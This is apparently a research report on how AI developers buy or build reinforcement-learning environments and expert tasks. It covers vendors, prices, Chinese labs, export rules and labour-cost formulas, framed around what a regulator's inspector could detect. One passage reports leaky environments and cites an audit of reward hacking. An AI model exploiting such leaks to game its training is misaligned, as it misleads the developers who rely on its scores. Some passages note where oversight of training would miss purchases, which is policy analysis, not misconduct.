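OpenAI has also bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, the copies would have cost $4 million to $18 million in total, at about $20,000 each. OpenAI could keep using them even if it stopped buying new ones. An inspector who began collecting invoices today would miss these copies, as well as the rollouts that developers save from old environments and reuse in later training.

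Anthropic has advertised jobs on several teams that build environments. *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* describes a team that extends Anthropic's models to new fields. Each engineer chooses valuable tasks, designs the scoring, manages vendors and measures whether the model improves, for a salary of $350,000 to $850,000. *Research Engineer, Universes* (2026) describes another team, which builds highly realistic environments for long tasks with interruptions and unclear instructions. *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* advertises a job designing environments for office work, which Anthropic thinks requires training on real organisations' data and workflows. Public suites are weakest on office work, so Anthropic is already working on the environments that would be hardest to download.

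Anthropic's *Software Engineer, RL Data* advertises a job on a team that builds data pipelines, tools for collecting human feedback and the sandboxes in which tasks run. Its sample projects include cutting the time from a rough idea to a checked task from days to hours, and letting a busy expert review a task in under five minutes. Anthropic may not have reached these goals. At five minutes per task, about 24 full-time reviewers could check the 50,000 tasks a month that Foody said some leading developers might buy.

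A five-minute review would work much better for some tasks than for others. Some of Mercor's professional tasks still had minor problems after several rounds of review, and a five-minute review of a financial model would probably miss more. Even with faster review, someone still has to write the task and, if it needs one, a reference solution.

### Anthropic's vendors and the standards it sets

Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, according to Kourabi and Patel. It is often a new company's first customer, and it sometimes gives the company advice on building environments and an exclusive contract. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to push prices down. Managing so many suppliers takes work, and they believe this is why Anthropic makes vendors use particular sandbox frameworks in most fields and has built a platform for dealing with them.

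Anthropic's job advertisement *Full Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning* supports the claim about the platform. The job involves building websites and tools that vendors use to create, submit and revise environments. One sample project would automate a new vendor's access to Anthropic's store of containers, issue its access tokens and check the environments it submits. Another would test whether environments work and are suitably difficult before Anthropic trains on them. A platform like this implies common technical standards, but the specific claim about sandbox frameworks still depends on Kourabi and Patel.

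Estimates of what Anthropic spends on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars a year and predicts that developers' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach $450 million, less than half the amount The Information reported. Neither the $1 billion figure nor Wing's estimate comes from a record of payments, and the $1 billion may include kinds of environment that Wing did not count.

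The platform could help an inspector who had access to Anthropic's records, because it presumably brings together submissions that no single vendor sees in full. Without that access, the inspector would have to find and question more than a dozen small companies, some of them very new.

### When the developer owns the environment and buys the tasks

A developer can also build the environment itself and pay a vendor only for tasks. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, an essay by seanzcai for companies that sell training data, reports that some AI developers already do this. They give vendors a specification and get back packages made up mostly of tool calls, rubrics and scoring functions. Some also want a record of how an expert reasoned through the work.

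Suppose a developer has built its own copy of a customer-records system like Salesforce. It could give a vendor a list of the copy's functions, some sample data and a format for graders. The vendor would then hire sales managers to write 500 tasks. The vendor would not need the copy's source code or learn how many rollouts the developer ran or what other applications it had copied. But the vendor would still learn everything else a custom order reveals, including the professional field and the tools the model will use, which are the most useful facts for enforcing a narrow-tool rule.

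OpenAI's work with Handshake shows how much a vendor can learn from tasks alone, without seeing an environment. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes Project Stagecraft, in which Handshake pays freelancers at least $50 an hour to invent a persona in their own industry and write tasks that reflect real work. A contractor said between 3,000 and 4,000 freelancers had worked on it. Handshake can tell that OpenAI wants its model to understand many occupations, and an inspector would learn more from that than from an order for a copy of one application.

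Anthropic buys narrower work from Snorkel AI, another data vendor. According to Business Insider, about 1,000 software engineers give feedback meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, answer more like a professional developer. Two of them said they earned $280 per task. Snorkel can therefore tell that Anthropic wants Claude Code to resemble a professional developer, but it would learn little from this project about Anthropic's plans for office work.

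Some buyers want tasks based on jobs that contractors have done. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* quotes an internal OpenAI document, seen by Wired, in which the company asks contractors to turn past work that took hours or days into tasks. OpenAI told them to remove personal and confidential information first, but legal experts warned that they might miss some of it. Anyone who handles these files could learn a good deal about what work OpenAI wants its agents to do.

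A developer could reduce what vendors learn about its model by measuring task difficulty in-house. Mercor runs a client's model to check the rubrics, but a vendor that submits tasks through a platform like Anthropic's may not need access to the model, because the developer can run the tests after delivery. The developer would probably still have to return some of the results, because a vendor that never learns which tasks were too easy can't make the next batch harder.

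Exclusive contracts are another clue to what a developer values. According to one industry writer, seanzcai, Anthropic seeks exclusive rights when a vendor invents a new type of environment and otherwise prefers "raw data". Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusivity makes a deal four to five times as expensive, so a developer that pays for it probably considers the environment important to its plans.

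### Google's applications and Cursor's users

Google already owns Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Maps, so it can skip the slow step of checking a copy against the original. It would still need starting data, a way to reset each rollout, tasks and graders.

Google's product managers can also see how hundreds of millions of people use its applications. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that it was "mostly a matter of time and politics" before Google used this behaviour to train its Gemini models, which implies that it had not yet done so on any scale. They report that Google has limited how fast outsiders can collect data from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder for other developers to copy.

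Google also buys environments. Kourabi and Patel say its purchasing is decentralised, with researchers on different teams ordering what they need, mostly for coding and computer use and especially for machine-learning work. An inspector who asked one central office for a list of purchases might therefore get an incomplete answer, and could conclude even less from a lack of orders for copies of office software at Google than elsewhere.

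Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Other developers may get some of the same benefits through partnerships like these. An inspector who would recognise a supply of training material at once on a vendor's invoice could miss it in a contract for a product partnership.

Cursor has fewer resources than the large developers but can build training tasks from its users' programming sessions. Kourabi and Patel, writing from outside the company, say carefully selected user data enabled it to train competitive models of its own. Their account is better evidence of what Cursor can do than of how much it has replaced purchases from vendors. Cursor's advantage is mostly in programming, where developers need vendors least.

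### Bringing the workforce inside

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has hired its own trainers from the beginning. It has advertised for "AI tutors" since its launch and was increasing that hiring in January, according to Kourabi and Patel, who compare this with OpenAI's in-house team. Barber and Denain also cite xAI's job postings as evidence that it builds environments. If tutors write and grade the tasks, xAI's spending on expert work will appear in its payroll and not in a vendor's order book. Neither account gives the number of tutors or the share of their time that goes to tasks for agents, so it is hard to know how much buying they replace.

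Meta acquired much of its capacity by investing in a vendor. Kourabi and Patel describe Scale AI, which had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, as mostly absorbed by Meta since its June 2025 investment. Some of Scale's staff joined Meta's Superintelligence group, mainly as leaders and in safety and evaluations. They presumably brought experience managing large groups of contractors, which is harder to find than professional knowledge. Scale has kept some outside contracts and still produces evaluations, so Meta has not devoted the whole company to building tasks for its own use. But an inspector could no longer treat Scale's records as independent evidence about Meta.

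Smaller acquisitions can also replace purchases from environment vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get their private code repositories, which they can turn into coding environments. An inspector looking only at environment vendors would miss such a deal.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would install software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training (Roytburg, 2026, citing Reuters). A Meta spokesperson confirmed the purpose in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), saying that models need real examples of how people use computers, such as navigating drop-down menus. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative.

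Meta employees could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme, as Washenko reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026).

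Two months later, Meta had not restarted the programme. The company said the programme had not been cancelled and would be optional if it returned. Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer tried to collect this data from its own staff, but it doesn't establish that the data improved an agent.

seanzcai ranks recordings of real work above tasks that experts invent, which he calls "contrived" data, because hired experts work in artificial settings and often lose details that matter on the job. But a recording of someone filling in a form doesn't necessarily show what they were trying to achieve or whether they succeeded. A developer can train a model to imitate the clicks, but to use the same work for RL, the developer would have to infer the goal, recreate the files and applications as they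 were at the start, and write a grader.

A developer that recorded its own employees would give vendors no evidence of the work, but a large company would find the recording hard to keep secret. Reporters learned of Meta's programme within days of the memo to staff. A smaller developer, or one whose employees had more reason to stay silent, might have kept such a programme secret for longer.

### Has any developer stopped buying?

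No leading American developer is publicly known to have stopped buying environments and tasks altogether. One could have stopped without this becoming public, since it would have no reason to announce it and vendors rarely name their customers. The clearest sign of a shift towards in-house work is a remark by a founder quoted by Barber and Denain about "substantially more in-housing". OpenAI's and Anthropic's job notices are consistent with that remark, but several of the advertised jobs also involve working with vendors.

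Demand for outside vendors doesn't appear to have collapsed either. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, reached a valuation of $750 million. A valuation reflects what investors expect, so it is only indirect evidence of sales. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build their own environments, but that the size and difficulty of the work still create demand for outside specialists.

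Meta's investment in Scale gave other developers a strong reason to stop using a major vendor, so their reaction is more informative. Several mostly stopped using Scale, though according to Kourabi and Patel, business was already moving to other suppliers such as Surge. Despite some interest in hiring their own labellers, the developers seem on the whole to have looked for vendors they trusted more. They were competing with one another and could not risk a long interruption. A developer that feared a regulator more than it feared its rivals might accept the delay.

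A shared technical standard is also making it easier to combine purchased and in-house environments. Engineers from Meta's PyTorch project sit with the vendors Mercor and Fleet on the committee that runs OpenEnv, the shared format for environments, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. A developer whose own environments use the same format as a vendor's can replace the vendor's one at a time without rebuilding its training system.

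OpenAI and Anthropic already have engineers who build environments, software for collecting expert work, and procedures for checking that work. If either company stopped buying from vendors, it could keep the copied websites it had already bought, but it would find the thousands of outside experts harder to replace. An inspector who had to choose should therefore pay more attention to orders for expert tasks than to orders for environments, which a developer can stop placing much sooner.

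## How Chinese developers combine building and buying

American developers have built up their in-house teams with good vendors always available, so their experience can't show how a developer would manage without vendors. Chinese developers have had much weaker vendors at home, which makes their experience the closest test of in-house building. The test is imperfect because American vendors also sell to Chinese developers.

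### What researchers told a visitor

In spring 2026, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited several leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he asked whether they bought environments from American companies or had similar suppliers in China. The researchers replied that, in their experience, the data industry was of fairly poor quality and building in-house was often better. They spent a lot of their own time making environments, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba had labelling teams that could help.

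Chinese developers build in-house partly because vendors' quality is poor, but Lambert found that they also strongly prefer to own their technology. Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan train their own general-purpose models, where similar American companies would buy a service. This preference predates the trade in environments. Wu et al. (2025), in *Global data empires*, found that many American companies outsourced data labelling, while Chinese companies kept it in-house or sent it to labelling bases in smaller inland cities. Local governments often help run those bases, so the bases' records would be less useful to an inspector than an American vendor's if the state were trying to hide the training.

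Much of the labour comes from students. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), another traveller's account of the same trip, describes doctoral students who intern for one or two years with full access to their employer's data and computing power. Most are computer scientists in their mid-twenties, which helps to explain why Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published large collections of coding tasks. These students are less likely to have the professional knowledge that office tasks require.

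The environments are sometimes flawed. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the version history, as OpenSWE's did. Employees told them that Chinese developers assign too few people to checking environments, because project leads want senior researchers working on new capabilities and want to avoid delays. CMLKevin and Sun were seeking support for an auditing service, so they had a reason to stress the problem. They also blame unreliable environments from Chinese vendors, and don't say who built the ones Xiaomi released.

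### Half a billion dollars a year

A Forbes report from August 2026 seems at first to conflict with Lambert's account. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

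Mercor's revenue offers a rough check on the $500 million total. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), repeats a Forbes figure that only about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. Even if all of it had arrived in the second quarter, 2% would be about $12 million, or $49 million a year. Other American firms would then have to account for at least nine-tenths of the $500 million. Surge is large enough to account for a good part of that, but the calculation is a reason to treat the total with some caution.

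If the total is right, each of the six spends about $83 million a year on average. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from an American advocacy group, estimated that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, or 12 times as much. The gap can't all be attributed to in-house work, because Chinese developers have less to spend on everything. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China's build-out of AI infrastructure is 15% to 20% of the American level. The $500 million also leaves out purchases from Chinese vendors, and Chinese developers have avoided some expert work by training on the outputs of American models.

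There is better evidence that at least some of the money buys environments. EconoTimes also summarises an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which linked nine American companies to work for Chinese developers, though some may not have sold environments. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

The purchase is surprising because Alibaba's own researchers built SWE-Universe, the collection of more than 800,000 coding tasks. Alibaba may have bought from Mercor before it had the collection, or it may have wanted harder tasks with more reliable graders.

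For office work, a vendor's tasks are probably worth more. Mercor trained Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's open models, on 1,928 of Mercor's own tasks, which specialists had prepared. By Mercor's own report, the model's success rate on a separate test of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. This suggests how much a Chinese developer could gain from an American vendor's expert tasks, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba bought them.

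### Why both accounts can be true

Lambert's researchers mostly described the quality of the data industry around them, while Forbes's figure is about American firms. A developer that finds local vendors disappointing has reason both to build its own environments and to buy abroad.

The two accounts also come from different kinds of people. Lambert noticed that Chinese researchers often dismissed business questions as somebody else's problem, so they may not have known what their employers were buying. Some may have preferred not to say. A reader who claimed to work at one of the companies commented that Lambert had missed the rivalry between them, perhaps because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor.

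Companies also differ in how they combine building and buying. The most detailed comparison is in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "the ferocious AI data companies"), a November 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet Silicon Star. Most of the article's information on purchasing comes from a single unnamed data vendor.

| Developer | In-house data work | Outside purchases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reportedly occupies 90% of researchers | Has created a data-purchasing post |
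| Moonshot | Little specific evidence | Rarely buys, according to the vendor |
| MiniMax | Little specific evidence | Has only recently begun to organise purchasing |
| ByteDance | Has a labelling team | Bought more in 2026 |
| Tencent | Has an AI data department | Bought more in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Has a labelling team and a very large set of coding tasks | Bought more in 2026 |

The increase at the three largest companies may partly explain the contradiction, since Lambert visited in the spring and the companies could have done much of their buying after that.

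Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models this summer, as Dagher (2026) notes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. If Moonshot trained K3 with hardly any outside environments, that would be the best evidence yet that a developer can build a strong general agent without vendors. But SemiAnalysis, the firm Kourabi and Patel work for, believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and that these greatly improved an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot could have bought environments for K2 and stopped before K3, or a rival vendor might not have known about its orders.

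### Who does the data work

Silicon Star attributes the claim that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers do data work to people it describes only as informed. They said that very few researchers there study algorithms, and that a group waiting for chips may label data in the meantime. "Data work" could include cleaning text and running tests, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers build environments. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek, one of China's most respected developers, assigns data work to its best people.

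Other companies find this harder. An industry insider quoted in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a long article on the Chinese data trade, says ByteDance's video-generation team had excellent data because its leaders started early and did much of the work themselves. The insider thinks someone earning 100,000 yuan a month (about $15,000) does far better data work than someone earning 30,000.

The insider said the language-model teams didn't copy this approach because the system for rewarding staff had broken down and nobody wanted to lead the work. At many large Chinese internet companies, researchers win promotion with papers and new model designs. Someone who spends a year cleaning data or correcting graders has little to show a promotion committee. A developer can therefore have plenty of capable engineers and still produce poor environments, and hiring more engineers won't help if they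 also avoid the work.

The three largest companies have reorganised to deal with this. ByteDance merged several purchasing and quality-checking teams into one top-level department called AI Data and Security. Tencent put its chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, in charge of its AI data department as well. Yao has argued that data will be the most important area of competition in the next phase of AI. Alibaba gave control of data purchasing to its most promising researchers.

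It is too early to know whether any of this has improved the environments. The changes at ByteDance and Alibaba cover purchasing as well as in-house work, so neither company seems to be preparing to stop buying. An inspector should now find it easier to locate ByteDance's orders in one place, while Alibaba's may be spread among individual researchers, much as Google's are.

### Why they still buy

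The most obvious reason the big developers buy data is that they want more of it, in more fields, than their own teams can produce. Vendors also have to keep supplying new material, because a developer that has bought 100,000 items can rework them into 300,000 and has little reason to buy the same thing again. Its next order has to cover another branch of law or medicine.

Budgets and legal risk matter too. A purchasing manager who works with leading developers told Z Finance that rich companies had approved large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips were hard to get, but the data money was already approved, and more data was unlikely to make a model worse. If many companies reason like this, their spending overstates how much they depend on vendors, because they could cancel some orders without losing much.

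The same manager said that some data is legally doubtful because of copyright or privacy, and that an outside vendor is a useful go-between. A private company has good reason to care about that legal risk. A state building agents in secret would probably care much less, so it would have one less reason to buy from a vendor and leave a purchase record.

Many domestic suppliers still do poor work. Z Finance describes one order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, with a budget of 50 yuan (about $7.50) each. The main contractor kept almost 40% and passed the job to a regional firm for 30 yuan an item. The regional firm passed it to campus agents for 12 to 15 yuan, and students did the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan. Developers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in most of the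 rest with scripts.

This order was for questions and answers, which are much simpler than environments, but an inspector tracing environment purchases could encounter the same chain of contractors. The firm that makes the material may not know which developer ordered it, and the firm that does know may have little knowledge of the work. Some purchases don't involve a data vendor. The founder of an app company told Silicon Star that a friend at DeepSeek had suggested selling the app's user data. One vendor, Humanlaya, looks for the emails and business records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, and uses them to recreate a working office for a model to practise in.

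Silicon Star also reports that many Chinese vendors still deliver task recordings in which every step is fixed in advance. Such recordings work for imitation training but not for RL.

The better vendors are improving quickly. In September, UniPat, which is less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating an investment from backers including Alibaba and Tencent that would value it at $2.5 billion. Its public test has agents complete 106 tasks in 23 business applications, so the company can evidently build working software environments. If Chinese developers can soon buy good environments from domestic vendors, they will no longer be a useful example of in-house building, and much of the evidence of their purchases will be held by companies that an American or international inspector may not be able to question.

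The size of this domestic market is uncertain. Z Finance estimates Chinese budgets for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is less than Forbes's figure for American sellers alone. Forbes may be counting a lot of routine labelling that Z Finance leaves out, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

A ban on American data sales would show how well Chinese developers can replace what they buy. The US Commerce Department issued a major new rule on China and AI in November, but it deals with chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting American chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

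According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also covers chip exports to five more countries and the manufacture of advanced chips, and it formally removes an earlier control on exporting the weights of AI models.

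None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists restricts the sale of environments, tasks or expert labour. Mercor doesn't seem to expect a ban soon. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers.

The chip rule could still affect how much Chinese developers buy, though the direction is unclear. With fewer chips, a developer can run fewer rollouts and will use up its tasks more slowly. But it may also have more money left for data, and more researchers with time to label it while they wait for computing power.

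Dagher argues that the US government could stop data sales to Chinese developers under existing law. ARI wanted the export bureau to monitor data-annotation companies worldwide, which is close to monitoring purchases, although ARI's aim was to protect American industry. Republican congressman Michael McCaul said that a company that wants US government contracts should not also help a Chinese company that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

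Competitors are adding to the pressure on Mercor. Kulikova reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Scale AI and Micro1, another data company, criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor reportedly won a US government contract in July. Only about 2% of its revenue comes from China, so it could give up its Chinese customers fairly easily if it had to choose.

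### What a real test would look like

A ban would test forced replacement only if Chinese developers lost access to the material itself, not just to American sellers. They could buy from sellers in other countries, such as the Australian firm Appen, which according to Weinberg and Hornstein already serves Chinese developers. They could also keep using environments they already own. Tasks stop being useful sooner than environments do, so the effects would probably appear first in professional fields where a developer relies on a steady supply of new expert tasks. Those effects might take a full generation of models to appear.

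Other changes could easily hide the result. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers facing tighter limits on their access to chips while American AI companies restrict the use of their models. If Chinese agents fell behind next year, any of these losses could be the cause.

Comparing fields would help separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of losing American vendors. Suppose that, before a ban, a Chinese developer's model was five points behind the best American model on new private tests of both coding and finance. A chip shortage should hurt both scores. If a year later the gap was still five points in coding but had grown to 15 in finance, the most likely explanation would be the loss of expert tasks. If both gaps stayed at five through two generations of models, and the developer had not found another foreign supplier, in-house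 work and domestic vendors would together have replaced the American ones. To credit in-house work alone, an inspector would need to know that the developer had not moved its orders to a domestic vendor like UniPat.

Even a model that fell 15 points behind in finance could still be a general agent that a narrow-tool rule forbids.

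## What full replacement would cost and how long it would take

Researchers have published the costs of several collections of coding tasks, but no developer has said what it would cost to build in-house everything it now buys. An estimate has to combine vendors' prices with the hours of expert work needed to build each task.

### Reported prices

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Source |
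|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An exceptionally complex programming task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A good copy of an application like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A "single environment" for a leading developer | Over $10 million | Interconnects |

The first four prices date from January 2026, and the Slack figure comes from one interviewee. The fifth price is the least reliable because it is something Lambert had heard about Anthropic and OpenAI before visiting China in the spring.

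Prices for an "environment" vary so much partly because people use the word for different things. In programming, it often means one container with one task, since setting up another repository is cheap. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks and still count as one environment. Barber and Denain say some people use the word for a collection of containers. For $10 million, a developer could buy about 33 copies of Slack or 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each. If Lambert's figure is right, it probably describes a large package of software and tasks. An inspector who found an invoice for "one environment" would have to ask how many tasks it included.

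Prices also depend on whether the vendor can sell the same material to other developers. A vendor may charge $1,000 for a task that cost it $2,000 to make, because it expects several buyers. A developer that made the same task in-house would pay the full $2,000, because it would be the task's only user.

Full replacement would save the vendor's margin. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents seen by The Information. Mercor expects a margin of 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If it reaches those margins, its customers will have a much stronger commercial reason to do the work themselves, whatever regulators do.

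### The computing behind each task

A developer spends money on a task again when it trains on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost at $2,400 per task. They started from the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for the output of Grok 4, xAI's model at the time, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up that income. They assumed that a rollout would use 500,000 tokens, that a training run would need 64 rollouts of each task, and that the developer would use the task five times across its experiments and final runs:

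$$\frac{500{,}000 \times \$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$7.50 \times 320 = \$2{,}400$$

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing rollouts of about 100,000 tokens, which would put the cost at $480. They expected rollouts to become five times longer within a year, in line with a trend Epoch AI had observed.

They therefore argue that developers should pay a few thousand dollars for a task, since it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on computing for a $100 task that teaches the model very little. All three work at Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. The argument is sensible, but $2,400 probably overstates a developer's own costs, because the price of Grok 4 included a profit. If the computing cost a third of that price, the total would be $800.

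*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. The two estimates use roughly the same number of rollouts, so the gap comes almost entirely from the price per rollout. Redwood also suggested that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on making an environment as on training with it, give or take a factor of ten, which supports a weaker version of Mechanize's argument.

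One reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a developer would want around 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts in each. A training run would normally spread those 10,000 rollouts over many tasks. The reader may have been thinking of an environment with many tasks, while Redwood was counting the rollouts for a single task.

These estimates matter for in-house building because they indicate how much computing a developer wastes on each bad task. If 10% of a developer's 100,000 tasks have faulty graders that nobody notices, the developer wastes $24 million of computing at $2,400 per task. At $100 per task, it wastes $1 million and may decide that better checking isn't worth the trouble. As training becomes more expensive, a developer has more need for the careful human work that is hardest to replace.

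### What developers spend now

Lambert had heard that leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on environments. That is below the $1 billion Anthropic had reportedly discussed and well above Wing VC's estimate of tens of millions.

Contract sizes offer a rough check on these estimates. Barber and Denain report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at one newer developer had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. If Anthropic had a seven-figure contract with each of 12 vendors every quarter, it would spend between $48 million and $480 million a year. That range is more consistent with Lambert's figure than with the $1 billion, though one or two very large contracts could change the result. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall.

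Spending on all kinds of training data is much larger. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article from late 2025, cites insiders who put it at more than $10 billion a year, mostly from five companies, which would average at least $1 billion each. The total includes labelled data and ratings of chatbot answers as well as tasks for agents, so a developer replacing only its agent training would have to replace just part of this data.

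The total has probably grown since then. 茄子 reports that Mercor's sales in June 2026 were equivalent to $2 billion a year and that the company told investors to expect $2.8 billion by December.

### A formula for the labour

Most of the cost of replacing expert tasks is people's time. A simple formula gives the annual cost $C$:

$$C = \frac{N \times h \times w \times (1 + q)}{1 - r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks the developer accepts in a year, $h$ is the hours an expert needs to write one draft, and $w$ is the hourly cost. The checking overhead $q$ is review time as a fraction of writing time, and $r$ is the share of drafts the developer rejects.

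If a developer wants 100,000 tasks a year and rejects 30% of drafts, it needs about 143,000 drafts. If each draft takes eight hours to write and four to check, the work would take about 1.71 million hours. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $171 million. At 1,800 working hours a year each, it would require about 950 full-time workers.

Each accepted task therefore takes about 17 hours and costs $1,714. That price is close to the top of the range in Barber and Denain's interviews, which is some evidence that the inputs are realistic. The time also falls between the 12 hours per task that auditors needed for FinancialAuditBench and the 57 that Handshake's bankers needed.

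The inputs are still guesses, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Case | Inputs changed | Annual labour cost | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | None | $171 million | 950 |
| Short, simple tasks | 3 hours, $50, $q$ = 0.25, $r$ = 0.2 | $23 million | 260 |
| More rejected drafts | $r$ = 0.5 | $240 million | 1,330 |
| Long specialist tasks | 20 hours, $150, $q$ = 1 | $857 million | 3,170 |
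| 50,000 tasks a month | $N$ = 600,000 | $1.03 billion | 5,710 |
| A small collection | $N$ = 10,000 | $17 million | 95 |

In the specialist case, writing the request, solution and rubric might take 20 hours, reviewers might spend another 20, and the team might throw away three drafts in ten. That works out at 57 hours per accepted task, the same as the bankers' total.

Raising the rejection rate from 30% to 65% doubles the cost, because the developer has to write twice as many drafts to get the same number of accepted tasks. A new team will probably reject a lot of drafts, or accept too many bad ones and waste computing on them later. The formula counts a rejected draft as worthless, although reviewers can often repair one, so it may overstate the cost for an experienced team.

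The hourly rate depends mainly on who does the work. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge's labelling platform pays around $30 an hour. At that rate, the illustrative case would cost only $51 million, but few lawyers or bankers would work for that little. At $100 an hour, a salaried expert would cost $180,000 a year, including benefits and office space, which is low for a senior lawyer or banker.

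Models can reduce the hours by drafting documents and checking for obvious mistakes. If they halved the time spent on both writing and checking, the illustrative case would need 475 people instead of 950. But developers want longer tasks every year, and the harder work could offset much of this saving.

### Engineers, application copies and sandboxes

The formula leaves out the cost of the software. Mechanize offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000 in 2025, according to Dataconomy, and Anthropic's advertised range for environment engineers goes higher. A team of 100 at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year in salaries.

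That team should be large enough to build the environments. At vendors' prices, 50 applications as complex as Slack would cost $15 million, which equals the salaries of 30 of the engineers. The other 70 could write graders, maintain the sandboxes and turn repositories into coding tasks. Simulated tools that don't need to reproduce a real interface would add little to the cost, since models can now write them for about a dollar each.

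The developer also has to test how difficult each draft is for its own model. Sixteen attempts at each of the 143,000 drafts would be 2.3 million rollouts, which would cost $17 million at Mechanize's figure of $7.50 each. If each rollout occupied a sandbox for two hours at 10 cents an hour, the sandboxes would add less than $500,000. Full desktop environments might cost ten times as much, which would still be a minor expense. The sandboxes and computing for the training itself aren't replacement costs, because the developer would need them even if it bought its tasks.

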